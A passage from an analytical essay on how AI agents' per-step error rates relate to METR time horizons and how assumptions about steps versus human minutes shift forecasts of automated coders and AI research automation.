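where *P* is the regularised incomplete gamma function, *r* is a noise rate and *q* is roughly the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. If *q* is 2, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²))

The table compares this with the simple compounding formula when both give 50% at 100 steps.

| Steps | Same risk at every step | Threshold formula, *q* = 2 |
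|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

With the threshold formula, accuracy stays nearly perfect for a while and then drops quickly. The average error per step is 0.13% in a 50-step task and 0.69% in a 100-step task.

Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks, including addition, reversing a list and the chains that Zhao later used. They ran about 200,000 prompts on three 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. They report that a constant, independent error rate fits badly, while their formula fits well in almost every case. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but it worked once the prompt told the model which method to use. This may be because the model had been using different methods for problems of different lengths.

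The formula's good fit doesn't establish the mechanism, because the formula has two adjustable numbers and fits about as well if the noise grows with the square root of the length. A separate test gives the mechanism some direct support. When prompted to label every digit with its place, which should make the right digit easier to find, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied long numbers more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

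### Predicting success from a known number of steps

Even an exact count of steps is therefore not enough to predict success. In Zhao's pilot, Qwen3-8B completed 87% of the 24-step tasks. If its error rate per step had stayed the same, it would have completed about 76% of the 48-step tasks (0.87 squared), but it completed at most 22%. The error rate from the shorter tasks didn't apply to the longer ones, even though the steps were all of the same kind and the model had all the information it needed.

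The compounding formula can allow for this if the per-step error *e* depends on the number of steps:

success = (1 − *e*(*N*))^*N*

A measurement at one length then gives the error only at that length. The usual rule that halving the error doubles the number of steps an agent can complete can also fail. If the per-step error grows in proportion to *N*, halving it at every length lets the agent complete tasks that are only about 41% longer.

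The error rate per step doesn't always depend on length. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) tested five models on three kinds of step-by-step reasoning. On two of them, the leading models' accuracy followed the simple formula, with a constant success rate between 92% and 99% per step. With 40 trials at each length, small departures from a constant rate would be hard to see. Still, the simple formula can be a reasonable approximation for some tasks, and researchers have to test several lengths to find out which.

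### From counted steps to agent work

None of these studies measured how long the tasks take people, so their results can't be placed on METR's scale. If we guess that a person needs 10 seconds for each lookup and addition, the 2,176 steps that GPT-5 managed at 80% success would take about six hours, while its 80% horizon on METR's tasks is 25 minutes. That gap would mean that either METR's tasks contain many more steps per minute than the running sum, or GPT-5 is much more likely to get each of their steps wrong.

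The artificial tasks also prevent models from writing a program, which is the most sensible way to do them. An agent with tools would write a short program to add up 2,000 numbers, and the program's accuracy would not fall as the list grew. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), models that could hand a set of synthetic step-by-step tasks to a tool succeeded 77% to 95% of the time, while models that relied on reasoning alone succeeded 17% to 45% of the time.

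How an agent keeps its records can matter as much. In *Parsing the Stream* (2026), agents had to total values scattered over 120 steps. Agents that updated a written total at every step succeeded in 26 of 30 runs, compared with 7 of 30 for agents that kept all the values in view and added them up at the end. When a fifteen-line program kept the total, agents succeeded in all ten runs.

Real agent work can also be harder than these tasks, because the agent has to choose its own steps and its context fills with text that varies in relevance. Zhao points out that nobody knows whether tasks that take people longer also give agents longer or more demanding material at the start. If they do, agents may be more likely to make mistakes in the early steps, as in the experiments with longer lists.

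Records of real agent runs provide only suggestive evidence. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. In the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the fatal error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through. The risk of error could still rise during a task, because agents often continued long after the fatal error, which makes it look early. Without successful runs for comparison, the study also can't show how risky the first part of a task was.

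## How does the proxy distort forecasts based on compounding reliability?

Forecasters use time horizons to estimate when agents will be able to do a month's or a year's work unaided. The compounding formula gives them a reason to expect steady exponential growth. Fogelson and colleagues argue that the per-step error *e* halves at regular intervals as computing power grows. If they are right, and the number of steps is proportional to human time, the horizon doubles each time *e* halves.

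The historical record fits this argument well. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. The first two fit the argument because an agent that makes fewer mistakes or repairs more of them has a lower per-step error.

Many forecasts add a feedback loop, in which agents that can finish longer tasks do more of the AI research, so the next agents improve faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers some evidence for this loop. In this pilot, people had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to help. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up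 of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, but its result, unlike the forecast of exponentially growing horizons, doesn't depend on any link between minutes and steps.

### Steps that don't keep pace with minutes

Suppose, as in the model of Mertens and colleagues, that the number of steps grows as a power of human time:

*N* = *c* × *t*^*g*

where *c* is a constant. If *g* is 1, steps are proportional to time. If it is 0.7, a task ten times as long has only five times as many steps, and if it is 1.2, it has about 16 times as many. With the same per-step error throughout, the compounding formula gives

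50% horizon = (0.693 / (*c* × *e*))^(1/*g*)

so halving *e* multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/*g*). The last row of the table is for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about a working week.

| | *g* = 0.7 | *g* = 1 | *g* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of halving *e* on the 50% horizon | × 2.7 | × 2 | × 1.8 |
| Horizon's doubling time if *e* halves every 7 months | 4.9 months | 7 months | 8.4 months |
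| 80% horizon as a fraction of the 50% horizon | 1/5.1 | 1/3.1 | 1/2.6 |
| 99% horizon as a fraction of the 50% horizon | 1/420 | 1/69 | 1/34 |
| 99% horizon of the 40-hour agent | 6 minutes | 35 minutes | 70 minutes |

Exponents in this range are realistic. The comparison of the two OSWorld benchmarks gave an exponent of about 0.6 for agents' actions. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* compared the cost of solving each problem for models and for people. For most models, cost grew more slowly than human time, with an exponent below 1. Only a few exponents were above 1, and several of those came from more elaborate agent set-ups. Cost, like human time, isn't a count of steps, but the result suggests that the exponent depends on the agent as well as the tasks.

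*Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of 23,392 agent runs, gives an opposite example. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If steps were independent and their number were proportional to task length, it would have succeeded on 33.0% of tasks about four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. An exponent of about 1.2 would produce that drop. The longer tasks may have riskier steps as well as more of them, since another model's rate of early failures rose from 2% on the shortest tasks to 11% on the longest. The table applies whether or not the steps are riskier, because the horizons depend only on how the total risk grows with human time.

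A fixed *g* changes the doubling time but leaves growth exponential. If per-step error halves every *T* months, the horizon doubles every *g* × *T* months. Someone who starts from a measured fall in error and wrongly assumes that *g* is 1 will still predict exponential growth, but with the wrong doubling time. Someone who starts from the horizon trend avoids this error, because the observed doubling time already includes the effect of *g*.

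High-reliability horizons are much more sensitive to *g*. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons. This is correct if *g* is fixed, because the ratios between the horizons then stay constant. But the ratio between the 50% and 99% horizons differs by a factor of 12 between the first and last columns of the table, so forecast dates depend on the value of *g*. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon will reach the present 50% horizon in 31 months if *g* is 0.7, 22 months if it is 1, and 18 months if it is 1.2.

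### How a changing exponent creates or hides acceleration

The exponent may also differ between short and long tasks. The horizon takes *g* × *T* months to double, where *g* is the exponent for tasks of about that length. Horizon growth can then speed up or slow down even while the per-step error keeps falling at the same rate.

Take an agent with a horizon of 30 minutes, and suppose that each later agent's per-step error is half its predecessor's, with a new agent every seven months. Steps are proportional to time in tasks of up to 2 hours. Beyond that, three things might happen:

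| Months | *g* stays at 1 | *g* falls to 0.5 | *g* rises to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min |
| 7 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 14 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 21 | 4 hours | 8 hours | 2 hours 50 min |
| 28 | 8 hours | 32 hours | 4 hours |

On a chart of horizons, the middle scenario would look like a breakthrough at month 14, and the last like a slowdown. A changing exponent can also hide a real breakthrough. If per-step error began to halve twice as fast just as *g* rose from 1 to 2, the horizon would keep doubling every seven months.

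METR's tasks have at least one such irregularity, the flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes. Tasks longer than a day could have another, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that tests that assume a straight line would not detect it.

### The faster growth since 2023

Horizons have recently grown faster than METR first estimated. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's figures for the enlarged suite, which show horizons doubling every 196 days over 2019–2025 (95% confidence interval 162 to 223) but every 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161). In November 2026, Faisal reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

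The conversion from steps to minutes could in principle explain the entire drop in doubling time from 196 days to 3.6 months. If per-step error kept falling at the same rate, *g* would have to be about 44% lower for long tasks than for short ones. If it started at 1, it would now be 0.56, close to the rough exponent from OSWorld. Overestimating human times by more on longer tasks would have the same effect, and most of the times in the newest suite are estimates.

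Measures that don't use human time help to test this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at three such measures alongside METR's horizons. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones. Progress had accelerated on METR's horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines described each of these measures best, one for models that reason before answering and one for those that don't. Progress was two to three times as fast among the reasoning models.

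The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is unlike the work developers have been training them for. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

At least some of the acceleration is probably a real change in ability, because neither the Epoch index nor the mathematics index uses human completion times, so errors in those times can't have caused the acceleration in either index. Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models on the results.

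The size of the acceleration is much less certain, because the scale of a test-score index could also be stretched in places. In a November 2026 study of progress at Anthropic, METR estimated that scores on the company's internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions.

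A different definition of the horizon gives much faster growth even from the same METR data. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a human-relative horizon, the longest task on which an agent is more reliable than METR's baseliners. If success follows METR's curve for both, with coefficients *a* and *b* for the agent and *a*ₕ and *b*ₕ for people, the two curves cross where

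log₂(*t*) = (*a* − *a*ₕ) / (*b* − *b*ₕ)

This horizon is 4.5 hours for GPT-5, about twice its ordinary horizon. According to the post, it has doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. It grows so fast because agents' success used to fall more steeply with task length than people's, and the difference is disappearing. When *b* reaches *b*ₕ, the denominator is zero and the horizon becomes infinite, although the agent may still fail most long tasks.

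This measure avoids counting steps because people and agents face the same tasks, but it depends on how often baseliners failed, which METR considers a poor guide to what people can do. With stronger hypothetical baselines, the post's projected date for agents to overtake people at every task length moves from September 2026 to April 2027. The evidence for faster-than-exponential growth also depends heavily on which models are included, according to the post.

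### One parameter and two decades

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a much larger model from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, extrapolates METR's horizon trend to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. It also allows for slower growth in computing power and for AI speeding up AI research.

It also has a parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", that allows each doubling of the horizon to be easier or harder than the one before. In a note for METR on the limits of time horizons, Thomas Kwa, the first author of the original paper, points out that changing this parameter can move the forecast arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for choosing its value.

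A simplified version in calendar time shows why it has so much influence. Suppose the best agent has a horizon of 40 hours and the next doubling takes four months. The table gives the time until the horizon reaches each of three possible thresholds.

| Each doubling takes | One working month | One working year | 100 working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 8 months | 18 months | 29 months |
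| The same time | 8 months | 23 months | 49 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 9 months | 28 months | 89 months |

In the first row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 40 months. The parameter has little effect over a few doublings but an enormous effect over a dozen, and nobody knows how many are needed to reach an automated coder. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, asks whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough, or whether an automated coder would need a horizon of 100 years.

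The exponent *g* can produce any of these rows. If per-step error halves at a constant rate and *g* falls by 10% each time tasks double in length, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, while if *g* rises by 10%, each takes 10% more. So a gradual change in how steps relate to minutes, too small to notice in METR's few long tasks, could make a forecast early or late even if agents become more reliable at the same rate in both cases.

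The project has a theoretical reason for preferring growth faster than exponential. It expects that some future AI will outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon should eventually become infinite. The compounding formula allows an infinite horizon, but not if longer tasks keep adding steps and each step has a fixed chance of error above zero. Either the error has to reach zero or extra length has to stop adding risk.

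Something like the second may already happen when an agent can check its own work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes agents that keep testing and improving large software projects, so they can usually recover from a bad decision. It argues that 50% horizons are already growing faster than exponentially. But an agent doesn't need an infinite horizon to outperform people, because people also succeed less often at longer tasks.

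When Kokotajlo drops the assumption and uses pure exponential growth, with the other parameters unchanged, the automated coder arrives in 2034, five years later than in his main forecast. If the doubling time is also set to about four months, it arrives in 2030. He doubts that the other parameters should stay unchanged, because the horizon an automated coder needs depends on how one interprets long horizons.

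### Forecasts that rely less on horizons

By August 2026 the project itself was looking for alternatives. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls the horizon method's weaknesses "huge", because the required horizon is unclear and may not be finite, and because forecasters disagree so strongly about the shape of the trend. The method it gives most weight uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, which gives

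5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

or about May 2028. The threshold matters far less here. Raising it from 20 to 32, the value in the full model, adds less than four months, while raising the required horizon from a month to 100 years adds more than three years in the table above, even with constant doublings.

Today's uplift is harder to estimate, though. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. Starting from these values gives 44 and 13 months, respectively. Kokotajlo found it encouraging that horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave about the same date, but the forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen parameters to suit their existing views.

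Kwa's own model, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), doesn't use time horizons. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and assumes that the share of AI research that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as computing power and algorithms improve. Kwa describes the parameter values as basically educated guesses, so the model is simpler but not much better grounded in data. It shows that a model can forecast rapid automation without counting steps, measuring tasks in minutes or assuming faster-than-exponential growth.

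The project's latest forecast changed for a reason that had little to do with horizons. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They changed their minds because of METR's study of Anthropic, in which METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration there. Errors in the scale of Anthropic's index could weaken that argument, but errors in human time would hardly affect it.

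### Tasks of a month or more

A working month is 167 hours, about two doublings beyond a 40-hour week. At 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon that was 40 hours in November 2026 would reach a month in mid-2027. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it would get there in early 2028. METR's original trend line gave a date of 2030.

It isn't clear what such an agent could do. METR points out that all its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves collaboration. Kwa gives the example of an agent with a three-year horizon. It might be able to take a person's place on a three-year project if it got the usual feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. We can't tell which from the trend, because METR's suite had no tasks that involved a conversation with a person.

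Collaboration could raise or lower *g*. A month of work may add few steps at which an error is fatal if it divides into separate pieces, each with its own check. But negotiating requirements with several teams for a month may add more steps per hour than any of METR's tasks, because each agreement affects the others.

The difficulty of the tasks is just as uncertain. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* notes that people tend to imagine a month-long task as a lot of fairly straightforward programming, but that continuing METR's trend might instead lead to something like proving a difficult theorem. Extending the baseliners' success curve to one-month tasks gives people only about a 3% chance of success. That figure is uncertain because the curve is based on tasks of less than a day and the baseliners had reasons to give up early. Still, a "one-month task" on this trend could be one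 that very few people would finish.

Testing agents on longer work would settle some of this, but Kokotajlo expects the cost of creating tasks and timing people to rise with task length. He worried in 2025 that METR would have to stop measuring horizons by 2027, when knowing whether growth was still exponential would matter most. METR's November 2026 update extended the range and included work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Agents may therefore reach a one-month horizon on checkable software tasks well before they can do an ordinary month's research.

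### Extrapolating minutes without counting steps

Defenders of the chart can reply that the trend doesn't depend on a theory of steps. METR measured how long tasks take people and how often agents finish them, and the horizon has grown exponentially for years. Nguyen and Fithian criticise the conversion from minutes to difficulty, but they accept the exponential growth as an empirical finding because release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons. METR also found that, for models up to March 2025, exponential growth fitted much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. Kwa stands by the long-run doubling time and the extrapolation to a one-month horizon, but puts little weight on any one model's exact horizon.

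This is a good defence of short extrapolations. Neither a wrong but fixed *g* nor a constant error in the human times affects them. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between baseliners would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. Any predicted date would then shift by about four months at the present pace, or eight at the older one.

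Some uses in larger models are safe for the same reason. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* multiplies the growth rate of horizons by a number that describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. If task lengths follow a power law, the product is the rate at which the share of tasks beyond the horizon shrinks. Measuring tasks in steps instead of minutes would multiply the growth rate by *g* and divide the other number by *g*, so the product would stay the same. That other number is uncertain, ranging from 0.52 to 1.87.

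The defence is weaker for longer extrapolations. Continuing a straight line in human time assumes that each future doubling will need about as much progress as the past ones did, even if the forecaster never mentions steps. The AI Futures Project suggests as a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it has lasted so far. That would justify extending the line for several more years. But the trend was measured on tasks of up to about a day, and a dozen more doublings would take it to tasks that no one has timed.

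The trend in minutes also doesn't show how reliable an agent has become at each step. If an agent's horizon grows from a working week to a working month, its per-step error has fallen by 76% if steps are proportional to time (*g* = 1), by 63% if *g* is 0.7, and by 82% if *g* is 1.2.
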